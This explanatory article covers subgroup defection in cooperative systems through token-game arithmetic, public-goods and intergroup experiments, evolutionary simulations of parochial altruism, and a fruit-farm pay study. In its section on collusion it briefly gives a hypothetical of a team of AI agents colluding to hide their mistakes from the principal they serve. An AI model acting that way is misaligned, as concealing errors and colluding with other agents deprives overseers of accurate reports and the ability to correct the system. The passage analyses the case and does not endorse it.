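# Defection by subgroups against larger cooperative systems

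## How cooperation inside a subgroup can harm the larger system

Subgroup defection is cooperation among some members of a larger system that benefits those members but harms the system as a whole by more than they gain. The larger system can be any set of parties that share an arrangement, such as a firm, an army, a computer network or a team of AI agents. A subgroup is two or more of those parties, but not all, who can act together. An outsider is anyone who is affected by the subgroup's actions but does not belong to it.

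That definition doesn't require the members to be selfish. They can trust one another, keep their word and give up time or money for the rest of the subgroup, and the larger system can end up worse off as a result.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for building machines that cooperate better, lists exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of success. Exclusion is harm to people outside the cooperating group; one of their examples is the cryptocurrencies and reputation systems that help criminals deal with one another. Collusion, in their sense, is cooperation that undermines a useful competition, as when firms coordinate their prices or students share answers in an exam. Dafoe and colleagues still expected broadly shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. Arithmetic, with a few ideas from game theory,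 mostly explains how cooperation can do harm.

### Dilemmas for individuals

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's decision. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The amounts are ordered T > R > P > S. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (T instead of R) or defects (P instead of S). If both players reason this way, each gets P, although each could have had R.

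*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists the conditions that make a game a social dilemma. Each player must get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection (R > P) or from cooperating alone (R > S), and two cooperators must together receive more than a defector and the cooperator it exploits (2R > T + S). Players must also have at least one of two motives to defect: greed, where defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating (T > R), or fear, where defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives.

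Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. The definition doesn't cover what several players could gain by changing their choices together, which is what matters for subgroups.

The public-goods game extends the same dilemma to more than two people. In *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) gave 10 tokens to each of four people from the same locality. Players could keep their tokens or put them into a shared account. The researchers doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four, so each contributed token returned two tokens to the group but only half a token to its contributor. Each player ends with 20 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 10 if all four keep everything.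 But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 25, and the contributors get 15 each. Keeping everything earns a player the most tokens whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes.

### Six agents and three accounts

"Cooperate" has only one meaning when there is a single group and a single account, but it becomes ambiguous when people can cooperate at two scales. Grimalda and colleagues also ran a version with an additional account shared with people in other countries. A smaller game of the same design shows the problem and can be worked through by hand.

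Six agents form two groups of three, A and B. Each agent holds 10 tokens. A kept token is worth 1 to its owner. A token in the group account doubles, and the three members of that group split it. A token in the common account triples, and all six split it. The return on a single token then looks like this:

| Where the token goes | To its owner | To the owner's group | To the other group | To all six |
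|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group account | 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Common account | 1/2 | 1 1/2 | 1 1/2 | 3 |

The owner does best by keeping the token, the owner's group does best if the token goes into the group account, and the six together do best if it goes into the common account. A nested dilemma is a situation like this, in which the best choice differs for the individual, the subgroup and the larger system. Wit and Kerr (2002) name these three levels in their title, *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation in nested social dilemmas*.

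Each agent ends with 10 tokens if everyone keeps everything, 20 if everyone uses the group accounts, and 30 if everyone uses the common account. If group A uses its own account while group B uses the common one, B's 30 tokens become 90, which gives each of the six agents 15. A's members also get 20 each from their own account, so they end with 35 while B's members end with 15.

Treat each group as a single player and the results per member are as follows, with A's first:

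| | B uses the common account | B uses its group account |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the common account | 30, 30 | 15, 35 |
| A uses its group account | 35, 15 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 35, R = 30, P = 20 and S = 15. Each group earns more by using its own account, whether the other group cooperates (35 > 30) or does the same (20 > 15). The remaining condition, 2R > T + S, also holds (60 > 50). When both groups use their own accounts, each of the six agents ends up with 10 fewer tokens than if both had cooperated.

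Every agent in that table contributes all 10 tokens in every cell, so nobody free-rides and cooperation inside each group is perfect. The group accounts even do some good, because 20 is twice what the agents would have if they all kept their tokens, but the cooperation doesn't extend beyond each group.

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, set up the same structure in general terms. A contribution costs the contributor c and benefits either their own group of n people (parochial cooperation) or both groups (universal cooperation). In each case the benefit is larger than c, but the contributor's own share is smaller than c, so free-riding is the best reply at both levels. They used the same multipliers, 2 and 3, with groups of four.

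Those conditions create a dilemma for individuals, but a dilemma between groups requires one more, which follows from the token table. Suppose g groups of equal size share the common account, and each token is multiplied by m in the group account or by k in the common account. A token then returns m to its owner's group if put in the group account and k/g if put in the common account. The groups face a dilemma when k is larger than m but smaller than g times m. In the table, m is 2, k is 3 and g is 2, so k falls between 2 and 4. If the common account multiplied tokens by five, a group would get back 2 1/2 for each token it contributed, and its interest would coincide with everyone else's, though each individual would still prefer to keep the token. Adding groups reduces each group's return from the common account. With three groups, as in Grimalda and colleagues' experiment, a tripled token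 returns only 1 to the group that contributed it, no more than if the owner had kept it.

### When the whole loses

The rules of the token game fix every return in advance. Elsewhere somebody has to estimate them, and a simple test tells them what to estimate. Let an action cost its author c, bring the subgroup B in total (the author's share included), and have an external effect E on outsiders, which is negative if the action harms them. The subgroup gains if B > c. The whole loses if c > B + E. Subgroup defection is the case where both are true:

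B > c > B + E

That can only happen when E is negative, and the harm to outsiders has to exceed B − c, the subgroup's net gain.

Suppose an engineer spends an hour (c = 1) rearranging the queue for a shared machine so that her own team's jobs run first. Her team saves two hours in total (B = 2), and the other teams lose an hour and a half (E = −1.5). Her team is an hour better off, but the firm is half an hour worse off. If the other teams had lost only half an hour, the firm would have been half an hour better off, though those teams would still have had grounds for complaint.

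In the token game, suppose a member of group A puts a token into her group's account instead of the common account. She gives up the token either way, so the switch costs her nothing extra and c = 0. Her group receives 2 instead of 1 1/2, so B = 1/2, but the other group loses 1 1/2, leaving the six players with 1 less in total. Their combined earnings are 180 when everyone uses the common account and 150 when only group B does, because group A has switched thirty tokens.

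Baron (2001), in *Confusion of Group Interest and Self-Interest in Parochial Cooperation*, noted that people often make sacrifices for their group even when the harm to outsiders cancels the net benefit. His subjects did this less when he had them work out all the gains and losses.

The value of E in the token game depends on the baseline, because group A never takes anything from group B and only stops giving. Compared with a world in which A's members kept their tokens, the group account does group B no harm: c = 1, B = 2, E = 0, and the six gain. Group B loses 1 1/2 only compared with a baseline in which A was contributing to the common account. Whether a subgroup that withholds help is defecting therefore depends on what its members owed under the shared arrangement. If the six had agreed to use the common account, A broke the agreement, but if they had agreed on nothing, A merely failed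 to improve matters further.

Damage, by contrast, leaves outsiders worse off than if the subgroup had done nothing. Fujimoto, Sagawa and Kaneko (2016), in *Hierarchical Prisoner's Dilemma in Hierarchical Public-Goods Game*, modelled this with two groups that fight over a fixed resource. Members contribute to their own group at a cost to themselves, as with a tax that buys arms, and each group's share of the resource grows with the amount it collects. One group's gain is the other's loss, so E = −B, and the system as a whole always loses exactly c.

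With two groups of three and a resource of 60 tokens, their formulas give each of the six people 10 tokens if nobody pays. If the members of both groups pay what is best for their group, each group spends 15 tokens to win the same half it would have had anyway, and each member is left with 5. If the members pay only as much tax as suits them individually, each group spends 5 and each member keeps about 8.3. Full cooperation inside both groups is therefore the worst of the three outcomes, whereas with the group accounts it was better than no cooperation. This result holds when the groups are of similar size. Fujimoto and colleagues found that a much larger group does better out of the contest than it would if both sides reduced their efforts, so the two groups no longer share a dilemma.

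Psychologists have found that people also behave differently when helping their own group means harming outsiders rather than just withholding help from them. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues used a game in which cooperating with one's own group could either harm the out-group or leave it unharmed, and found less of this cooperation when it did harm. Baron (2012), in *Parochialism as a result of cognitive biases*, described people as more willing to sacrifice for their own group when the effect on outsiders comes from an omission than when it comes from an action. If that is right, members of a subgroup will have the fewest scruples about defecting when defection consists of not helping.

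### Free-riding, conflict and collusion

A lone free-rider also harms the larger system. If five agents use the common account and the sixth keeps her tokens, she ends with 35 and the other five get 25. But if all three members of A keep their tokens, they hurt each other, and each ends with 25 instead of the 30 they would have had if all six agents had used the common account. When they put their tokens in their group account, each ends with 35, so they have a reason to defect as a group.

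The remedies differ as well. Suppose the six agents agree to use the common account and to fine each agent one token for every token she keeps and a third of a token for every token she puts in a group account. Nobody receives the fines. A single member of A who moves her 10 tokens to the group account now ends with 28 1/3 instead of 30. No agent can gain by deviating alone, so universal use of the common account has become a Nash equilibrium. But if all three members of A move their tokens together, each ends with 31 2/3 after fines, while each member of B drops to 15. Game theorists call this a joint deviation. It requires trust, because any one of the three would do better by leaving her tokens in the common account while the other two moved theirs, and those two would only break even. The better A's members are at resisting that temptation, the less the fines protect B.

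Conflict between groups is not defection when no arrangement covers both. Dafoe and colleagues point out that greater cohesion in one country can pose risks to its rivals. Those rivals may suffer badly, but without a treaty, an alliance or some other common undertaking, the country has nothing to defect from.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, uses the word "conflict" more broadly. It applies the word to any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that somebody could become better off without anybody else becoming worse off. By this definition the result in which both groups use their own accounts is a conflict, because all six would rather have 30 than 20. The lopsided result is not a conflict, even though the six have 30 tokens fewer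 between them than they could have. As long as the agents cannot pay one another, no other use of the tokens gives B's members more than 15 without taking something from one of A's. A search for outcomes that everybody would want to leave will therefore miss a subgroup that defects successfully against partners who go on cooperating.

Hammond and colleagues write that collusion has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and that it usually breaks a law, rule or ethical standard. For AI systems, they widen the term to cover any unwanted cooperation, partly because it is hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends to collude, and partly because existing law may not apply to what AI systems do.

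Much subgroup defection is collusion in this sense, but the test with c, B and E doesn't require secrecy. The engineer could have rearranged the queue in full view of the other teams and the firm would have lost the same half hour. Collusion and subgroup defection can also differ when every agent in a system takes part. If a whole team of AI agents agrees to hide its mistakes from the company that runs it, no agent on the team is an outsider, and the loss falls on the principal, the person or organisation the agents act for. Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion. It is also subgroup defection if the principal counts as a member of the larger system, which it should in most cases because the system exists to serve it.

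### Harm to whom

Whether cooperation benefits or harms the whole system therefore depends on who is counted as a member. A price agreement among all the firms in a market is universal cooperation if only the firms are counted. If customers are counted too, the higher price just moves money from them to the firms, and the purchases that no longer take place are a net loss. The same problem applies even to the best outcome of the token game. When all six agents use the common account, they end with 120 more tokens than they started with, but in a real experiment those tokens come out of the researchers' budget, so there is no net gain if the researchers are counted as a seventh party.

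Adding up gains and losses also assumes that a token matters equally to everyone. If A's members were very poor and B's were rich, 35 for A and 15 for B might well be better than 30 for each.

Some systems have a purpose that can't be measured by adding up their members' gains and losses. If every student taking an exam shares answers, all their marks may rise and no student need lose anything, but the exam becomes worse at measuring who knows the subject. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the system's intended behaviour as well as by the agents' objectives, so the same cooperation can count as a success in a team and a failure in a market. Anyone who claims that a subgroup has harmed the larger system therefore has to say whose gains and losses count, or what goal the system is meant to serve.

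A larger system's stated goal may be a bad one. If two firms leave a cartel together and cut their prices, the cartel may well lose more than the two firms gain. They would then meet every part of the definition of a defecting subgroup, but their customers would be better off.

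## Loyalty to one's own group in laboratory games and simulated evolution

Arithmetic can show when loyalty to a subgroup does the larger system more harm than good, but not how often people choose that kind of loyalty, or why. Psychologists and economists have studied both questions with games that pay real money, and researchers have lately given similar games to AI agents. People's reasons affect which remedies work. If members of a subgroup harm outsiders only because they have no other way to help one another, offering them another way may be enough to stop them, but it will do little if they want the outsiders to lose.

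### Helping insiders with or without harming outsiders

A soldier who fights for his country helps his own side and hurts the enemy with the same act, so the act doesn't show which he wanted. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, introduced a game that separates the two motives. The game has two groups of three players, and each player divides 10 tokens among three uses. A kept token is worth 2 money units to its owner. A token in the within-group pool pays 1 unit to each member of the owner's group, including the owner. A token in the between-group pool pays the same but also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

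| Where the token goes | To its owner | To the owner's group | To the other group | To all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Within-group pool | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Between-group pool | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Putting a token in the between-group pool is a clear case of subgroup defection. The contributor gives up 2 units, their group receives 3, and the other group loses 3. The six players together therefore receive nothing from the pool, so B > c > B + E holds (3 > 2 > 0). If both groups put all their tokens there, each player gains 30 units from their own group's tokens, loses 30 to the other group's, and ends with zero. Each would have had 20 units if everyone had kept their tokens, and 30 if everyone had used the within-group pool.

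Both pools pay insiders the same amount. A player who cares only about her own earnings keeps her tokens, and one who cares about her group has no reason to choose the between-group pool over the harmless one. Only a player who wants the outsiders to have less, or wants to be ahead of them, has a reason to use the between-group pool.

Hardly any players used their tokens to harm the other group. They kept some and put almost all the rest into the within-group pool. When members of a group could talk to each other before playing, they gave more to their own group but were no more willing to harm the other one.

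If the between-group pool is the only way to help one's group, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma between the groups. Each group earns more by harming the other, whether the other keeps its tokens (30 units per member instead of 20) or also does harm (0 instead of −10). People do contribute to the pool in this version. But when pairs of groups played repeatedly, players who also had a harmless way to help their own group harmed the other group significantly less. Much of the harm in the version without that option therefore seems to come from people who want to help their group and have no other way to do so.

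This result is encouraging, but the game leaves out one common reason for attacking. Players gain nothing by striking first, because harming the other group doesn't weaken it or stop it from striking back. Strangers in a laboratory also have no history with each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, had football fans and supporters of political parties play the game. They also devised a version in which players choose whether to help only their own group or the other group as well. Hostility matters a good deal more in games of this kind, where players can express it just by refusing to help. This fits Baron's observation that people have fewer scruples about omissions than about actions.

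### Local and worldwide accounts

Halevy and colleagues' game has no account that benefits everybody, so it can't test whether people will pass up a benefit to their own group for the sake of a larger one. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2018) describes an experiment that offered this choice to adults in Iran, South Africa, Argentina, Russia, Italy and the United States. Players made three rounds of decisions, starting with the simple public-goods game among four local people and then playing two nested games, the last of which included people from other countries. They weren't told the results between rounds, so they couldn't adjust to what others had done.

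In that last round each player divided 10 tokens, each with the purchasing power of 50 US cents, among envelopes marked "Personal", "Local" and "World". A token in the Local envelope doubled, and the player's local group of four shared it equally. A token in the World envelope tripled, and the local group shared it equally with eight people in two other countries. Each player therefore got back 1 token from a token put in Personal, half a token from one put in Local and a quarter from one put in World. The local group as a whole received 2 tokens from a Local token and 1 from a World token, while all twelve players together received 2 from a Local token and 3 from a World token.

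Players in more globalised countries, and players with more connections abroad, gave more to the World envelope relative to the Local one. This supports the prediction that contact with the rest of the world makes people willing to help a wider range of others, over the opposite prediction that it makes them retreat into their own communities. The 2018 paper attributes part of the link to social identity, meaning how far people saw themselves as members of a worldwide community. Nobody was randomly assigned to a globalised life, so the link doesn't prove that globalisation caused the generosity. For example, open-minded people may both travel more and give more.

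However, Grimalda and colleagues found that people who identified with humanity as a whole pursued local and national goals at least as strongly as global ones, so a larger loyalty did not have to replace smaller ones.

*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025) reports a more recent experiment that did vary the choices on offer. The researchers recruited 1,401 people for a repeated online threshold game, in which a project pays out only if contributions reach a set level. Adding a local project reduced cooperation on the global one, and raising the global project's rewards restored it. Players' sense of which group they belonged to influenced how much they cooperated, and their cooperation in turn changed that sense of belonging.

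The local project weakened the larger one by competing for the same contributions, though it harmed nobody directly. However, there are few experiments of this type. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (2026) describes the evidence on global cooperation as limited compared with the evidence on ordinary social dilemmas.

### How altruism and hostility could have evolved together

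If people often make sacrifices for their own group, that tendency needs an evolutionary explanation, because someone who makes them should leave fewer descendants than a neighbour who doesn't. Hostility to members of other groups is also a disadvantage, because it risks injury and loses chances to trade. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, call the combination of these two traits parochial altruism. They built a computer simulation to see whether the traits could spread together even though each puts its bearer at a disadvantage.

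The simulated population consists of 520 foragers in 20 groups of 26. Each forager inherits two traits, one for altruism or its absence and one for hostility (parochialism) or tolerance, which gives four types. An altruist pays 0.01 to provide a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. A tolerant forager gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of another group that he meets in peace, or 0.026 if all 26 of them are tolerant. Those figures are enough to work out what each forager would earn, war aside, if everybody were of the same type:

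| Type | Pays to help own group | Hostile to other groups | Fights in wars | Payoff if all are this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | No | No | 0.036 |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | No | No | 0.026 |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.010 |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | Yes | No | 0 |

A population of parochial altruists earns less than half as much as one in which everyone is tolerant and nobody helps their own group. Parochial altruists cooperate fully within their groups, but they earn less overall because they forgo everything that groups could gain from one another.

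Parochial non-altruists are hostile but won't risk death for their group, so only parochial altruists fight. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, which Choi and Bowles published alongside the paper, gives the steps of each generation:

1. Each group meets another. The chance of a hostile meeting is one minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If half of each group is tolerant, that is 1 − 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%. In a peaceful meeting the tolerant members collect their gains.
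2. A hostile meeting turns into a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. With 60% in one group and 40% in the other, the chance is 20%. Evenly matched groups don't fight.
3. The group with more fighters wins with a probability of one half plus half the gap, which is 60% in this example, and otherwise the war is a draw. Either way, each fighter on both sides has a 14% chance of dying. After a defeat, each remaining member of the losing group dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap, here 50%. A gap of 40 points or more wipes the losers out.
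4. Children of the winning group take the places of the dead.
5. The members of each group play the public-goods game and have children in proportion to their payoffs. A child takes each trait from one parent or the other at random, and there is a small chance of mutation.
6. A quarter of each group moves to other groups at random.

Selection within a group works against altruists, because a contributor gives up 0.01 and gets back less than 0.001 as his share. It also works against hostile members, who miss the gains from peaceful contact. War causes selection between groups, because the winners' children settle on the losers' land.

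Neither altruism nor hostility to other groups can spread by itself. Tolerant altruists make their group richer, but Choi and Bowles fix the size of every group outside of war, so a richer group doesn't have more children. Hostile non-altruists provoke other groups and then don't fight. But if a group has many members with both traits, its hostility leads to wars, which its altruists tend to win.

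Parochial altruists also tend to fight groups with fewer parochial altruists than their own, because evenly matched groups avoid war. The land they win therefore goes to the children of groups in which their type is common. A fighter benefits a little by making his own group more likely to win, but in the simulation the risk of dying far outweighs that benefit. He would leave more descendants if he stopped fighting, which is why Choi and Bowles count him as an altruist.

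The simulation started with a population of only tolerant non-altruists and ran for 50,000 generations. The population spent most of that time in either a peaceful or a warlike condition. In the peaceful condition, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike condition, about two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could stay in either condition for a very long time and then switch in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War was most frequent partway between the two conditions, when 40 to 70% of people were parochial altruists and groups were least evenly matched.

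The result depends on groups staying different from one another, which depends on their size and on migration. Choi and Bowles found fewer parochial altruists and fewer war deaths when groups were larger or more people moved between them. As a rough calculation, if people join groups at random from a population in which half are parochial altruists, the gap between two groups of 26 has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the groups are four times as large, it is only about 7 points. Smaller gaps lead to fewer wars and make defeats less one-sided. Migration also shrinks the gaps, because moving a quarter of each group removes about a quarter of any difference that has built up.

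The 26 members are a single generation, so a whole group would number about 78, roughly three bands of foragers. Choi and Bowles took the migration rate from observed movements of hunter-gatherers. The simulation itself produced the frequency of war, which can therefore be compared with evidence. In the warlike condition, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Estimates for early humans from archaeology and ethnography are more than three times that. If those estimates are about right and apply to most early humans, the simulation doesn't need an implausible amount of killing. The results were less sensitive to the exact costs and benefits of altruism.

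*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* offers a more general way of seeing what such a mechanism needs. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022) derive in it how strong competition between groups has to be, relative to competition within them, for cooperation to survive. If a cooperator pays c to give somebody else b, the threshold is

λ* = θ × c / (b − c)

The numerator is what an individual gains by defecting among cooperators, and the denominator is what a fully cooperative group gains over a group of defectors. The factor θ is larger when few groups are highly cooperative at the start, and it equals 1 when every mixture is equally common. If θ = 1 and the benefit is twice the cost, as in Choi and Bowles's public-goods game, competition between groups has to be stronger than competition within them. If the benefit is three times the cost, it has to be more than half as strong.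 The model shows how strong selection between groups has to be, but it can't confirm Choi and Bowles's account of hostility, because groups with higher average payoffs replace others without any need for war.

Many biologists doubt that selection between groups was ever strong enough in humans to have this effect. Some field evidence also fits the simulation poorly. Researchers studying riots in Northern Ireland found that conflict went with lower donations to both communities, rather than higher donations to people's own side. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that genes like the ones in their simulation exist, and claim only that such genes could have spread in this way if they did. They add that teaching and upbringing can readily redirect or override human parochialism. The simulation is best read as showing that loyalty and hostility can support each other, without proving that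 people inherit a tendency toward war.

### Expecting insiders to return the favour

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed a simpler explanation, that people favour insiders because they expect insiders to favour them back. If that is right, much of what looks like altruism toward the group comes from people who expect to benefit from it.

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) reviews the experiments behind this idea. The first varied a classic design by Henri Tajfel, in which people in arbitrary groups divide points between anonymous members of their own group and another, and also receive points from others. Yamagishi and his co-workers repeated this design and added a condition in which the allocators earned a fixed amount, whatever anybody else decided. People favoured their own group in the classic version but not when their pay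 was fixed. If they had simply liked insiders more, fixing their pay should have made no difference.

In a later prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated more with members of their own group only when they believed the other person also knew they shared a group. Without that knowledge, the other person couldn't be expected to treat them as a fellow member.

When everyone decides at the same time and anonymously, being generous to one insider can't make any other insider more generous, so a player strictly maximizing their own payoff would keep the money. This explanation therefore works only if people carry over a habit from everyday life, where group members do remember who helped and who didn't.

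Later evidence suggests that expectations play a large role but probably aren't the whole explanation. In a meta-analysis, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) found that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. People also expected more cooperation from insiders, by a similar amount. Favouritism was stronger when both sides knew each other's group, as Yamagishi's account predicts.

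The most useful comparison is between social dilemmas, where expected reciprocity should matter, and dictator games, where it should not because one person divides a sum and the recipient can do nothing. Balliet and his co-authors found a pooled effect of 0.42 in games where players' results depended on one another and 0.19 in games such as the dictator game. *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* (2018) describes favouritism as absent from dictator games, but the pooled figure is the better guide because a single experiment can easily miss an effect of 0.19. That effect is a small preference for insiders that expected reciprocity does not seem to explain.

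If people cooperate more with insiders and expect correspondingly more cooperation from them, that match doesn't show which comes first. Someone may expect insiders to be nice because they already like them. The fixed-payment experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers changed what people could expect, and the favouritism disappeared.

In *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues (2015) had students play a prisoner's dilemma in which they could choose how much to cooperate. Each student played against ten people from their own city and university and ten from another. The favouritism in both behaviour and expectations was about as large as in the meta-analysis, but it developed over the rounds. The meta-analysis likewise found stronger favouritism in repeated games with changing partners from the same group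 than in one-off games. People learning what to expect from each group might well produce this pattern, which a fixed liking for insiders would not produce by itself.

### Treating outsiders as interchangeable

Learning can also produce favouritism between groups that don't differ at all. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019) simulates 1,000 individuals with arbitrary group labels. Each repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma with the same ten neighbours, where cooperating takes 1 from the player's payoff and adds 3 to the partner's. No individual likes or dislikes any group or inherits a tendency to cooperate.

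Each individual keeps two running estimates for every neighbour: p, the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the individual does, and q, the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the individual defects. Cooperating looks worthwhile when 3p − 1 > 3q, that is, when p exceeds q by more than a third. Both estimates start at 1/2, so everybody defects at first. Each mutual defection lowers q, first to 1/3, then to 1/4. After five of them q is 1/7, the gap exceeds a third, and the individual tries cooperating. Once two neighbours both reach that point, their cooperation reinforces itself. The cooperation rate in the simulation rises to about 84% and is the same within groups as between them.

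Montrey and Shultz then added a well-documented human bias, the tendency to see outsiders as more alike than they are. Individuals track each insider separately but keep only one pair of estimates for the entire other group. At first, this briefly raises cooperation with outsiders above cooperation with insiders, because someone with five neighbours in the other group can learn from all of them at once that defection leads to worse results.

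Mistakes and new arrivals keep causing defections, so cooperation between the groups collapses while cooperation within them continues. About one action in a hundred is a mistake, and one individual in a hundred is replaced each round by a newcomer who knows nothing and begins by defecting. When someone in the victim's own group defects, she lowers her estimate of that one neighbour, and the two can repair their relationship. When someone from another group defects, she lowers her estimate of that entire group and punishes neighbours who had nothing to do with it. They see her punishment as an unprovoked attack and blame her whole group for it.

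Montrey and Shultz found that larger benefits from cooperation reduced the favouritism. Having more groups also reduced it, because fewer of an individual's neighbours then belong to any one group and a quarrel draws in fewer people. Reducing the number of neighbours helped when there were 20 groups, but with only two, cooperation between them failed even if each individual had just three neighbours.

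The simulation can explain how arbitrary labels come to matter among people who deal with each other repeatedly. It explains favouritism in a one-off laboratory game less well, because players have no record of either group to learn from and would have to bring their expectations of insiders and outsiders with them.

Seeing outsiders as interchangeable isn't always enough to sustain favouritism, either. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) studied cooperation among people who never meet twice and so rely on reputation. They judge insiders by personal reputation and each outsider by the reputation of that person's group. Of the 4,096 combinations of rules Masuda tested for assigning reputations, some kept favouritism stable, but only with a double standard. A person who refuses to help an insider with a good reputation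 loses their own, while a person who refuses an outsider from a group with a good reputation may keep theirs. When the same rule applied to both refusals, only cooperation with insiders and outsiders alike survived.

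## Workers and managers who favoured their friends on a fruit farm

The players in most of these experiments never met one another and had little money at stake. The economists Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul studied people who lived and worked together for months on a large British soft fruit farm. The farm weighed what each person picked, so the economists could track each picker's output from day to day and see what happened when the farm changed how it paid pickers or their managers.

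### Pickers who slowed down for one another

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005) compares two schemes for paying the pickers. Under the first, pickers' pay depended on how fast they worked relative to everyone else in the field that day. The farm set the rate per kilogram by dividing a target for average hourly pay by the average number of kilograms picked per hour. Partway through the season it switched to piece rates, where a picker's pay per kilogram no longer depended on how much the others picked.

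Suppose ten people work in a field and the target is £6 an hour. Under relative pay, these are the results of three different paces:

| Pace per hour | Rate per kg | Fastest picker earns | Each of the others earns | Farm pays | Fruit picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pick 10 kg | 60p | £6.00 | £6.00 | £60 | 100 kg |
| One picks 11 kg, nine pick 10 kg | 59.4p | £6.53 | £5.94 | £60 | 101 kg |
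| All pick 15 kg | 40p | £6.00 | £6.00 | £60 | 150 kg |

A picker who speeds up earns 53p more, and her nine colleagues lose 53p between them. If everybody speeds up, they all work harder for the same £6. The pickers therefore face a social dilemma in which picking slowly is the cooperative choice, but their employer loses when they do so.

Productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates than under relative pay, far more than one would expect if pickers thought only of themselves. In the example, a selfish picker gets 53p for an extra kilogram under relative pay and would get 60p under a piece rate set at the same level, and in a larger field the difference would be even smaller. Bandiera and her co-authors concluded that under relative pay the pickers took some account of how their speed lowered the others' pay. If they had cared about the whole field's welfare as much as their own,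 they would have worked even more slowly.

Pickers held back more when they worked alongside friends. After the switch to piece rates, when a picker's speed no longer hurt anyone else's pay, having friends in the field made no difference on average. Neither a general dislike of working hard in company nor the time of year can explain this change.

To test whether pickers held back out of kindness to their friends, the study compares a crop where they could see how fast the others were working with one where tall plants hid them from one another. Under relative pay, pickers held back only in the first crop. Kind pickers should have held back in both, because speeding up lowers colleagues' pay by the same amount whether or not they can see who did it.

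This is what we would expect if the pickers were enforcing the slow pace on each other. A picker who can see her neighbours knows whether they are keeping to it. If they aren't, she can stop holding back too, or treat them coldly that evening. Behind a tall hedge of fruit, pickers can't check each other's pace. The comparison doesn't show which of these pressures mattered, and the two crops may differ in other ways. But any other explanation has to account for why the pay scheme mattered in only one crop, and a difference in how hard the crops are to pick wouldn't explain that. The result resembles Yamagishi's fixed-payment experiment, in which people stopped favouring insiders once insiders could no longer return the favour.

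Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2010) later qualified part of this finding by studying settings where one person's work has no effect on another's output or pay. Pickers still worked faster alongside friends who were more able than they were, and more slowly alongside friends who were less able. These effects can cancel out on average, which is probably why friends seemed not to matter under piece rates in the earlier study. Some of the slowing down under relative pay may therefore have come from a wish to keep pace with friends. Because this too depends on workers seeing their friends, it slightly weakens the case for enforcement, but it doesn't explain why the switch to piece rates raised productivity so much.

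### Who lost when the pickers held back

Workers without friends in the field gained too, because a slow pace kept the rate per kilogram high for everyone. The fastest pickers were probably the exceptions, since relative pay rewards people who beat the average. Someone who could pick 18 kg an hour while the rest picked 15 would have earned £7.20 an hour. At a common pace of 10 kg she earned £6, though with much less effort.

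In the example, a field with 3,000 kg of fruit takes 300 hours to pick at 10 kg an hour and 200 hours at 15 kg an hour. At £6 an hour, the farm pays £1,800 in wages at the slower rate and £1,200 at the faster one, so the slower picking costs it £600.

But the pickers receive the extra £600, so it cancels out when both sides are counted. That leaves 100 additional hours in the field to weigh against the comfort of working more slowly. The slow pace was wasteful if pickers would rather work 200 fast hours than 300 slow ones for the same money. If they'd rather work slowly, it may have harmed only the firm, and by no more than the pickers gained. The restraint would then not count as subgroup defection, which requires a loss to the whole. Delay could still make the slow pace a net loss, since soft fruit doesn't keep and customers may have to wait for it. Figures in kilograms per hour can't settle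 this because they don't measure how tired the pickers were.

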